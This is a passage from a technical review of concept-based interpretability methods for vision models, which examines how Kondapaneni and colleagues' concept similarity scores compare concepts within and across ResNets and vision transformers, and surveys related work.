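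Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that replacing the optimisation with an encoder saves computation but loses some precision. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites a proof that an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU can't recover sparse coefficients optimally. The lasso is even simpler, since it has no ReLU. But the proof doesn't apply directly, because it concerns dictionaries with more concepts than activation entries. Kondapaneni and colleagues have ten concepts and at least 384 entries, so their regression is subject to the constraint but not to the extra difficulty of an overcomplete dictionary.

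### Other differences between the ResNets and the ViTs

The ResNets and ViTs in the comparison differ in much more than architecture, and several of the differences could affect SMCS.

The first is that activations and concept vectors are non-negative for the ResNets but can have either sign for the ViTs. In the table for v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (1, 1), all four rows are possible for a ViT, but only the first two are possible for a ResNet with non-zero activations, because the others require a negative entry. The constraint can therefore interfere in more ways when activations are signed, which would make the coefficients harder to predict with one linear rule. It is unclear whether it interferes more often in practice. Fel and colleagues found that 44% of NMF coefficients were zero on a ResNet-50, so the constraint evidently matters for ResNets too. Kondapaneni and colleagues don't report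 the corresponding share for their semi-NMF coefficients.

The lasso may also suit ResNets better than ViTs. A ReLU acts on each channel separately, which somewhat favors aligning a feature with a single channel. No ReLU follows the last layer of a ViT, so the same feature might be spread over many entries of the class token. The lasso would then discard more of the signal, even if the feature were just as present in the ViT. Comparing how many weights the lasso needs for each family would test this inference.

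The training data differ too. Kondapaneni and colleagues state that all their models were trained on ImageNet, but the names of the ViT-S and ViT-L in the timm library show that both were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. DINO and MAE have a different problem, because their concepts come from bird species instead of the varied classes of ImageNet. NABirds also has far fewer photographs per class than ImageNet, so the classes with very few training images for the regression were probably bird species. If so, all of those regressions were for ViTs.

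The reconstruction errors may not explain the result, even though ViT-S and ViT-L have by far the highest. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that differences in this error might account for some properties of their similarity scores, but they don't give a formula for it, and it doesn't appear to be relative to the size of the activations. Multiplying all of a model's activations and concept vectors by ten would make the error ten times as large, or a hundred times if it is a sum of squares, without changing the concept coefficients or their SMCS.

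If the error is the square root of the sum of squared residual entries, it also grows with the number of entries in the activation, even when each entry is equally accurate. ViT-L's error is 1.78 times ViT-S's, and the difference in width alone (1,024 entries compared with 384) would make it 1.63 times as large. Width can't explain why MAE's error is more than three times DINO's, because their activations have the same number of entries. MAE may have larger activation values, a factorisation that fits them worse, or both.

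The relative error described earlier, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also uses, would make the models comparable. Without it, the values for the ResNets (176.2 and 205.5) and the ViTs (191.0 to 1,650.8) don't show which family has the better dictionaries. DINO's value lies between those of the two ResNets, so not all transformers have high errors.

A fairer comparison would not be hard to run. Semi-NMF also accepts non-negative activations, so one could use it for the ResNets and check whether the trend still holds. One could also replace the ViT-S and ViT-L with versions trained on ImageNet alone. Until someone does this, the difference between ResNets and ViTs is only an observation about six models under two extraction methods, and it might be due to the architecture, the factorisation, the training data or the regression.

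### Large coefficients as a possible common cause

The trend in the ResNets may have a simple explanation, which Kondapaneni and colleagues don't discuss. With a linear head, the class-level importance of a concept is its mean coefficient times v_i · w_c, the alignment between the concept vector and the class weights. Of two concepts with the same alignment, the one with the larger mean coefficient is therefore more important. It may also be easier to predict.

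One reason is that a coefficient with a large mean is usually positive, so the non-negativity constraint rarely changes it. In the example with normally distributed activations, the mean coefficient is 0.05 for a concept that is active in 10% of the patches, 0.40 for one active in 50%, and 1.33 for one active in 90%. (The unit is the standard deviation the coefficient would have without the constraint.) The best possible correlation also rises, from 0.52 to 0.86 to 0.98. If the three concepts were equally aligned with the class, the more important ones would therefore be easier to predict. This trend would not depend on how the network uses the concepts.

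The other reason is that a strongly varying concept dominates the activation entries it affects. Suppose one entry equals 3u_1 + u_2, where u_1 and u_2 are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The entry's correlation is 0.95 with u_1 but only 0.32 with u_2, so a sparse rule that uses this entry predicts the first concept well and the second badly. The rescaling in step 4 doesn't change this, because the entry is still mostly the first concept.

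If this explanation is right, the exceptions in ViTs would be concepts that have modest or rare coefficients but align strongly with the class weights. Such a concept has a large effect whenever it appears, so it can be important on average, but it would still be hard to predict. Signed concept vectors might make these cases more common, because semi-NMF allows concepts to cancel each other in the activation. This is all speculative, but comparing SMCS and importance among concepts with similar mean coefficients would test it directly, using only quantities that the method already computes.

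*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) gives an example of a concept that can be predicted from activations without dominating them. In one layer of a transformer, a hidden variable explained at most about 10% of the variance of the activations, yet a linear probe (a linear regression from activations to the variable) could read it almost perfectly, with an R² close to 1. According to the paper, this is possible because a variable can have its own directions in activation space, so other variables don't interfere with it, however large they are.

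The counterexample rules out a general law, but the explanation may still hold for this particular regression. An ordinary probe, which can combine any number of entries, does better when a concept has its own directions. The lasso also needs those directions to align with a fairly small number of entries. In the non-negative setting, a concept absent from most patches is still hard to predict linearly, whether or not it shares its direction with anything else.

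### Related results from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have repeated the comparison of SMCS and importance on other models. A few later papers address parts of the question.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines how well dense text embeddings predict individual sparse autoencoder features. For each feature, it trains a classifier on 80% of the data to predict whether the feature is active, and tests it on the remaining 20%. It leaves out features with fewer than ten activations in the test set and groups the rest by how often they are active. Predictability varied even among features of similar frequency, so frequency alone doesn't explain it in this setting. The paper suggests that very specific and very generic features are harder to predict. It also compares the quality of labels for the most and least predictable features, to check whether the least predictable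 ones were meaningless. However, the features come from text, and the experiment doesn't measure their importance to a prediction.

For ViTs, *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) shows that concepts can allow accurate reconstruction without being important to the model's output. It extracts concepts from the patch tokens of a ViT-B/16. After reconstruction, the model keeps almost all of its accuracy, with scores of 0.98 for both accuracy and concept insertion. But deleting the concepts has little effect on the logits, because the classification head takes the class token as its input, and that token still carries information from the original forward pass. Kondapaneni and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their concepts from the class token. The ViT-B/16 result supports the suspicion that methods designed for convolutional networks may behave differently on transformers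 for reasons largely unrelated to which concepts the transformers learn.

A method can recover concepts better while reconstructing activations less accurately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that standard sparse autoencoders treat the concepts in neighbouring patches as independent, although a dog usually covers several patches. On synthetic data, where the correct concepts are known, their alternative, which takes neighbouring patches into account, recovered the concepts better than standard autoencoders in 96% of comparisons on average. On DINOv2, it produced more interpretable concepts but reconstructed fine spatial detail less accurately. SMCS couldn't have shown the improvement in recovery because it measures agreement with the extracted coefficients, not the correct ones.

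In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) found a related gap between two goals that researchers often treat as equivalent: using one model's concept coefficients to reconstruct another model's activations, and making the two models' coefficients agree for the same image. When the encoders and decoders are linear, both goals lead to the same encoders. With sparse autoencoders, training for one goal did not reliably achieve the other. Linearity makes this problem easy, much as it makes unconstrained least-squares coefficients exactly predictable, but constraints on the coefficients break the equivalence.

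Two other papers compare the importance of concepts with how widely different models share them. Widely shared concepts might also be easier to recover from their own model, although sharing and recovery are different measures. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains one shared set of concepts on three vision models and reports a strong correlation between a concept's importance and its universality. This shows that important concepts in transformers are generally not specific to one model, but it may not hold for convolutional networks, since all three models are transformers.

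In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) found no such relationship in a much larger sample. They described each of 162 models by 50 dimensions and measured how often each dimension recurred in the other models. The correlation between a dimension's recurrence and its importance was 0.01. They defined importance as the dimension's contribution to reconstructing the similarities between images, so a dimension could be important without affecting any class score. This difference in definition may explain why the two papers disagree.

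Mahner and colleagues avoid one of the main weaknesses of the comparison by Kondapaneni and colleagues. They compute how similar a model's activations are for every pair of images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and factorise the resulting table instead of the activations. The similarities can't be negative even if the activations are, so the same non-negative factorisation works for every architecture. With this method, neither architecture nor training data, model size or performance explained which dimensions were universal. The sample included 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. Predicting each dimension from the model's own activations in that sample would test the difference between the families much more strongly than two ResNets and four ViTs can.

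## Reconstructing concepts from another model's activations

Suppose a ResNet-50 has a concept for hands lifting a barbell. To find out whether a ViT-S has it too, Kondapaneni and colleagues run the same patches through both networks and fit a regression that predicts the ResNet-50's concept coefficients from the ViT-S's activations. The correlation between predicted and true coefficients is the cross-model concept similarity, or CMCS. The regression is otherwise the same as for the same-model score, SMCS.

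### What a low score means

The two models may assign different images to a class, so Kondapaneni and colleagues pool both sets of images and recompute each model's coefficients on the pooled set, keeping the dictionaries fixed. The regression predicts from the second model's activations and doesn't use its dictionary, so a bad factorisation of the second model can't lower the score.

The score depends on which model's activations are used to predict the other's. Suppose one model's activations encode fur and whiskers separately, while another's encode only their sum. The first model's activations can predict the sum exactly. If fur and whiskers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the second model's activations can predict fur with a correlation of only 0.71.

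A low CMCS means that no sparse weighted sum of the second model's activation entries closely matches how the concept varies across patches, so the second model has no linear equivalent of the concept, or at least none that uses only a few entries. However, some concepts are hard to predict even from their own model's activations. If the SMCS is 0.5, a CMCS of 0.4 is only weak evidence that the models differ, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than the CMCS alone.

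### A concept planted on purpose

Nobody knows in advance which concepts two ordinary networks share, so Kondapaneni and colleagues added a known concept to the training photographs. They trained two ResNet-18s from scratch on NABirds, with a 20 × 20 pixel pink square at a random position in some of the photographs. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of one duck species, the Common Eider, so it was useful for recognising that species. For the second, it appeared on half of the photographs regardless of species, so it was useless. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy.

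Every eider photograph in the test images had a square, but only some of the patches cut from each photograph included it, so the factorisation could still separate the square from the bird. One of the first network's eider concepts responded mainly to the square. The second network's activations predicted this concept with a similarity of about 0, and the regression could not distinguish the square from the background. Similarity was still very high for two other eider concepts, the bird's black and white pattern and the water around it.

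This result rules out the worry that a regression with 512 activation entries to choose from could predict almost anything. But it is close to the easiest possible case, because the second network didn't need the square and nothing on a bird looks like one. The experiment also covers only three concepts from a single class, so it doesn't show how often the score would miss a subtler difference or report a false one.

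### Similarity and importance in four pairs

The main comparison covers four pairs of models at the penultimate layer. The two models differ in accuracy in the pairs ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 and ViT-S with ViT-L, and are about equally accurate in the pairs ResNet-50 with ViT-S and DINO with MAE. For each pair, Kondapaneni and colleagues plotted every concept's CMCS against its importance to the model it came from.

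Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. The ResNets had a long tail of concepts with low similarity and low importance. Every pair except DINO and MAE also had several concepts with low or medium similarity and medium or high importance. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that the differences between models come largely from concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, and that some models have a few important concepts of their own.

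In ResNets, unimportant concepts also tend to be harder to recover from the model's own activations, so part of the long tail would probably remain even if the second model were an exact copy of the first. Plotting the gap between SMCS and CMCS would show how much of the tail comes from differences between the models.

The claim about medium concepts is also hard to check. The plots show the density of points without counts, and the paper does not calculate how much each group of concepts contributes in total to the difference in output. With up to 10,000 concepts per model, "a few" unique ones could mean five or several hundred.

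As with the other pairs, most concepts are predictable between ResNet-50 and ViT-S, with some important exceptions. Without average scores for the ImageNet pairs, we can't say whether changing the architecture reduces similarity more than changing model size.

### Hands, barbells and weight plates

Two dissimilar concepts may share the patches with the highest coefficients, so looking only at those patches can mislead when comparing models. The regression minimises squared error, which penalises misses on the largest coefficients most, so it often predicts those coefficients roughly right and the rest poorly. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore show three groups of patches: those with the highest true coefficients, those whose predicted coefficients are much too high, and those whose predicted coefficients are much too low. Each group has at most one patch per photograph, and the true concept's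 top ten patches can't appear in the other two groups.

For the class "barbell", one ResNet-50 concept responds to hands and arms lifting a barbell. The regression from ViT-S predicted coefficients that were too high for patches showing weight plates and gym equipment, and too low for those showing people, hands and squat racks. Kondapaneni and colleagues infer that ViT-S has no feature for hands lifting weights. When they gave ChatGPT-4o the top patches and the over-predicted ones, it described people exercising in the first group and mostly equipment in the second. This agrees with their own reading of the images, although they had asked it for a difference between the groups.

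ViT-S might still have one feature for hands and another for barbells. Suppose it does, and the ResNet-50 concept has a coefficient of 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If hands and barbells each appear independently in half of the patches, the best linear rule gives these predictions:

| Patch | True coefficient | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| Hands only | 0 | 0.25 |
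| Barbell only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hands and barbell | 1 | 0.75 |

Much like the actual regression, the rule overestimates equipment without people and underestimates people lifting. Its correlation with the true coefficient is 0.82, but falls to 0.43 if hands and barbells each appear in only a tenth of the patches. So the barbell result is evidence that ViT-S has no single direction for the combination, but ViT-S may well detect both parts. Many of the concept's top patches also contain the vertical supports of squat racks, so ViT-S may be missing something about racks instead of hands.

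The regression can approximate a concept by combining neurons that respond to related features, as it did for a volleyball concept from ResNet-50. This concept responds to players in action, especially hands and arms near the net. Kondapaneni and colleagues examined the six ResNet-18 neurons that contributed most to the prediction. One responded to the edges of nets and to balls high in the air, another to athletes in indoor gyms, and a third to close-ups of nets with hands in them. The combined prediction was too high for patches that had a net or a high ball but no players in the right position.

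ResNet-50 and ViT-S each have important concepts that the other lacks. For "strawberry", ViT-S has a concept for mixed fruit that includes strawberries, and ResNet-50's activations can't predict this concept at all. It is one of the least similar concepts that still make a real difference to the output. Kondapaneni and colleagues caution that missing such a concept doesn't necessarily make a model worse at recognising the class, since there may be several correct ways to do so.

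### Random seeds and training data

Two networks trained in the same way also differ somewhat, because training starts from random weights. To see how much of the dissimilarity this explains, Kondapaneni and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on NABirds with four variants:

| Change in training | Accuracy | Dissimilar concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | Not given | Few |
| No waterbirds (169 classes left out) | 25%, compared with 34% | Slightly more |
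| Photographs of cars added | 37%, compared with 26% | Many more |
| ImageNet first, then NABirds | Not given | Most |

For the waterbird variant, they froze the network after training and retrained only the classifier on all the birds. For the car variant, they did the same with the original network, which had not been trained on the car dataset, so that both networks could be tested on birds and cars.

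Adding the cars lowered similarity in both directions. One new concept responded to the racing stripe of a Shelby Mustang, which the original network sometimes confused with the colour blue. The original network's car concepts, such as "yellow car", depended mainly on colour. These examples fit the idea that training on cars produces more specific car concepts. However, Kondapaneni and colleagues picked them partly because they were easy to interpret, and say the examples don't explain the whole difference.

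In the waterbird result, leaving out 169 classes lowered accuracy by nine percentage points but hardly increased the number of dissimilar concepts, so high similarity does not necessarily mean equal ability. This may be because the details that separate similar species are in the residual, which a dictionary of ten concepts per class leaves out.

For the transformers, the average CMCS between DINO and MAE was 0.80, and it was 0.80 again when both were fine-tuned with a different seed. Between two DINO models fine-tuned with different seeds, it was 0.89. The pretraining method seems to matter more than the fine-tuning seed. But the two DINO models started from the same pretrained weights, while DINO and MAE were pretrained separately, so some of the 0.09 gap might also appear between two separately pretrained DINO models. The average SMCS isn't reported, so it's unclear how close 0.89 is to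 the highest score one could expect.

### Matching concepts across layers

A regression for every pair of layers would take too long, so Kondapaneni and colleagues use a cheaper score for this purpose. The maximum concept similarity (MCS) directly compares the two models' coefficients on the same patches:

MCS_i = max over j of corr(u_{1,i}, u_{2,j})

Here u_{1,i} contains the coefficients of concept i in the first model, and u_{2,j} contains those of concept j in the second. A concept's score is its correlation with its best match. Averaging these scores over concepts, classes and both directions gives one number for a pair of layers. With 50 images per class, comparing all the selected layers of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 took four hours. The regressions for the last layer alone took two and a half hours.

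MCS tends to underestimate similarity because it depends on how both dictionaries divide the activations. Suppose one model's dictionary has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, while the other has one for ears and one for snouts. If ears and snouts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best match has a correlation of 0.71, although a regression on the second model's activations could combine the two and reach 1. MCS would also leave out a feature in the second model's residual, but the regression could still use it.

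At the penultimate layer, most concepts in the four pairs had a higher CMCS than MCS. Kondapaneni and colleagues call MCS a noisy lower bound. This describes the trend but isn't a mathematical guarantee, because the lasso penalty can push CMCS below the best direct match.

In all four pairs, the average MCS was highest in the early layers, fell gradually with depth, and rose slightly near the end. This fits the earlier finding that colours dominate the first layers of transformers, since two networks are more likely to share the concept "green" than "hands lifting a barbell". The late rise could mean that the models converge as they approach the same class labels. Some of the decline could also come from the score itself, if dictionaries split complex features in more varied ways than simple ones.

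When two networks belonged to the same family, layers at a similar relative depth matched best. For example, blocks 4 to 9 of ViT-S resembled blocks 5 to 20 of ViT-L. Across families, roughly the first half of the ResNet-50 layers best matched the first four blocks of ViT-S. This agrees with earlier work, which found that a ViT reaches similar representations at a shallower relative depth. A plausible reason is that self-attention can combine distant parts of the image from the first block, while a convolutional network needs many layers to do so.

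DINO and MAE didn't follow the pattern of equal relative depth. The first eight blocks of MAE resembled the first three of DINO, and similarity fell sharply in DINO's later blocks. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a difference between supervised and self-supervised training, but both models learned from unlabelled images before the same kind of fine-tuning. Their different pretraining tasks seem a more likely explanation.

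### Replacing one concept at a time

A low correlation might come from errors on patches where the concept hardly matters. The replacement test checks whether the errors affect the model's output:

1. Take the true coefficients of every patch and replace those of concept i with the ones predicted from the second model.
2. Rebuild the activations from these coefficients and the first model's dictionary.
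3. Pass them through the first model's head.
4. Do the same with coefficients predicted from the first model's own activations, and compare the two results.

The comparison measures the distance between the rebuilt activations, the KL divergence between the outputs (how far apart two probability distributions are), and how often the predicted class stays the same.

When the head is linear, a short calculation gives the effect on the logit. Let u_i be the original coefficient and û_i its replacement. The other coefficients don't change, so the rebuilt activation changes by (û_i − u_i)v_i. Multiplying by the class weights gives

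change in z_c = w_c · (û_i − u_i)v_i = (û_i − u_i)(v_i · w_c)

The constant b_c cancels. In the toy dog class, fur has an alignment v_i · w_c of 1.5, so underpredicting it by 1 lowers the logit by 1.5. Grass has an alignment of −0.5, so underpredicting it by 1 raises the logit by 0.5. The prediction for a concept orthogonal to the class weights could be wrong by any amount without changing the logit, although the rebuilt activation would still change.

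Since the importance of a concept in one image is φ_i = u_i(v_i · w_c), the change also equals

φ_i × (û_i − u_i)/u_i

as long as u_i isn't zero. This is the concept's importance times the relative error of the prediction. An error of 50% changes the logit by 1.5 if the concept contributes 3, but only by 0.01 if it contributes 0.02.

The results fit the calculation. Activations moved further apart as similarity fell. The KL divergence also rose for important concepts, but it stayed near zero for unimportant ones, however badly the second model predicted them. Whether the predicted class changed depended on both similarity and importance. Kondapaneni and colleagues found roughly the same trends in all four pairs.

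The prediction errors are large enough to change some classifications, so a low CMCS is not just a result of errors on patches that don't matter. We learn little about the networks from confirming the role of importance in the test, because with a linear head that role follows from algebra.

Errors on unimportant concepts are generally harmless, but a concept that is irrelevant to the dog logit can still align with the weights for "wolf". A bad prediction of that concept could then change the model's choice between the two classes. The near-zero effects in the experiment suggest that this was uncommon.

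The test can also miss errors that the two predictions share, because it compares them with each other and not with the true coefficient. Suppose the true fur coefficient is 3, the model's own activations predict 1.2 and the other model's predict 1. Replacing the model's own prediction with the other model's changes the logit by 0.3, but replacing the true coefficient with it would change the logit by 3. Comparing the two predictions is the right way to isolate the effect of switching models, but a small effect doesn't mean that either model predicts the concept well.

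DINO and MAE had higher similarity than the other pairs, but small drops in similarity changed their outputs about as much as larger drops did in the other pairs. Kondapaneni and colleagues can't tell whether the dataset or the pretraining is responsible. The dataset, NABirds, may be enough to explain it, because related bird species probably have similar logits, so a small change can make a different species the top prediction.

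### Other ways to find shared concepts

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) looks for single neurons that respond to the same things in different models, without first extracting concepts. The models include three ResNet-50s, two vision transformers and several generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images from random numbers. The method generates 1,600 images with a GAN and records where each neuron is active in each image. Two neurons match if each is among the five neurons most strongly correlated with the other, across all images and positions.

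For a typical dataset, Dravid and colleagues found around 50 concepts that all the compared models shared. The shared concepts for "tench", a fish that people often hold up in photographs, included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and simpler features such as outlines and shading. Some concepts thus occupy single neurons in both ResNets and transformers. The count probably understates what the models share, because a concept spread over several neurons in even one model would not produce a match, whereas CMCS can combine such neurons.

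Correlation can also produce false matches. In one image of a dog whose tongue isn't visible, "tongue" neurons in two models were active where a tongue would usually be. But the matched neurons do carry usable information. When Dravid and colleagues used them to help a GAN recreate real photographs, the results were closer to the originals on all three similarity measures.

Their method failed on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. The later paper *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of matched neurons between diffusion transformers and CLIP-style vision transformers at four sizes, so the failure doesn't extend to all diffusion models.

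Another approach is to train one dictionary for several models. Thasarathan and colleagues do this for three transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned to match images with captions), and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. In each training step, they choose one model at random and encode its activations as a sparse set of concept coefficients. A separate decoder for each model then reconstructs that model's activations from these coefficients. The loss is the sum of the three reconstruction errors, so a concept lowers it most if it helps reconstruct every model's activations.

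Coefficients from one model could partly reconstruct the activations of the others. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts were active about equally often in all three models. A few were active almost only in DINOv2, including those for lines converging in the distance and for tilted scenes. This seems plausible, since DINOv2 learned to recognise the same image across different crops.

A concept's importance correlated at 0.63 with the number of times it was active in all three models at once, and at 0.89 among concepts that were active in all three more than 1,000 times. Importance here is the squared length of the concept's average contribution to the reconstructed activation. A concept that is active more often will usually have a larger average contribution and more chances to be active in all three models. Some of the correlation is therefore built into the two measures, neither of which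 captures a concept's effect on a class score.

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder for each model. Only 23% to 38% of the shared concepts had a close counterpart (cosine similarity above 0.5) in these separate autoencoders. They take this as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. However, two standard autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn many different concepts, so the comparison needs a second run of the separate training as a control.

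Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, who developed RSVC, later turned to methods that look for differences directly. In a small experiment in *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025), they compared an early and a late version of a network that recognises the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8. The early version had 94% accuracy and the late one 98%, but the top images of their NMF concepts were practically the same. The differences were in the smaller coefficients, for images of digits that the early version was unsure about, and the usual displays leave these images out.

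Their new method, RDX, finds groups of images that one model places close together and the other doesn't. For each image, it ranks all the others by distance in each model. If image j has rank D_A from image i in model A and rank D_B in model B, the difference is

G = tanh(γ(D_A − D_B)/min(D_A, D_B))

The constant γ controls how quickly the value approaches its limits of −1 and 1. Dividing by the smaller rank emphasises close neighbours. A change from rank 1 to rank 101 gives a fraction of −100, while a change from 500 to 600 gives only −0.2. RDX then clusters the images with strongly negative values and shows a few from each cluster. Before comparing the two models, RDX can align them with a linear map, so that differences such a map could remove don't appear in the results.

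In photographs of primates, RDX showed that DINOv2 groups tan gibbons and gibbons with white chin fur separately, whereas DINO mixes them even after alignment. RDX also beat NMF, K-means and sparse autoencoders on a score that counts how often two images in a group are closer in one model than in the other. This is not surprising, because RDX selects images by nearly the same criterion. Kondapaneni and colleagues advise against optimising the score and recommend also checking the images. RDX has no importance measure, and only some of the differences it found between maple species corresponded to differences in classification.

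### Can a linear regression miss a concept?

A second model may encode a concept in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can recover. Suppose patches with the concept lie on a circle of radius 1 in a two-dimensional activation space, and patches without it lie on a circle of radius 3 around the same centre. If both groups are spread evenly, every weighted sum of the two activations has zero correlation with the concept, but distance from the centre separates the groups perfectly. A circular arrangement is plausible because a network might arrange images of an object by the angle from which it was photographed.

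Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scalars*, allow for such shapes by defining a concept as a nonlinear manifold, a possibly curved surface in activation space, instead of a direction. They report that this definition did better than linear ones in a sanity check. Across four vision transformers, they found universal concepts but also differences in how the models organise them, and models trained with more supervision tended to have less semantic organisation. These results suggest that straight directions don't fully describe transformer activations. They didn't test the CMCS regression, so the results don't show that CMCS misses concepts for this reason. All four models are transformers, so the results also don't show whether convolutional networks differ.

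At the penultimate layer, the second model's classifier is linear, so it can't use the distance from the centre of the circle either. Apart from its sparsity, a linear regression is therefore the right kind of test for which concepts could contribute to that model's logits. But it can miss information that the activations encode nonlinearly. This is a bigger problem at earlier layers, where the rest of the network is nonlinear and could still turn a curved concept into a direction.

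A more flexible regression has the opposite weakness. Given enough training images, it could learn to recognise hands lifting a barbell from almost any activations that preserve the picture's details, and its success would be due more to the regression than to ViT-S. One could control for this by fitting the same regression to the activations of an untrained ViT-S. If the regression predicted the barbell concept well from the trained network and badly from the untrained one, ViT-S would probably have learned something about hands and barbells that the lasso couldn't find.
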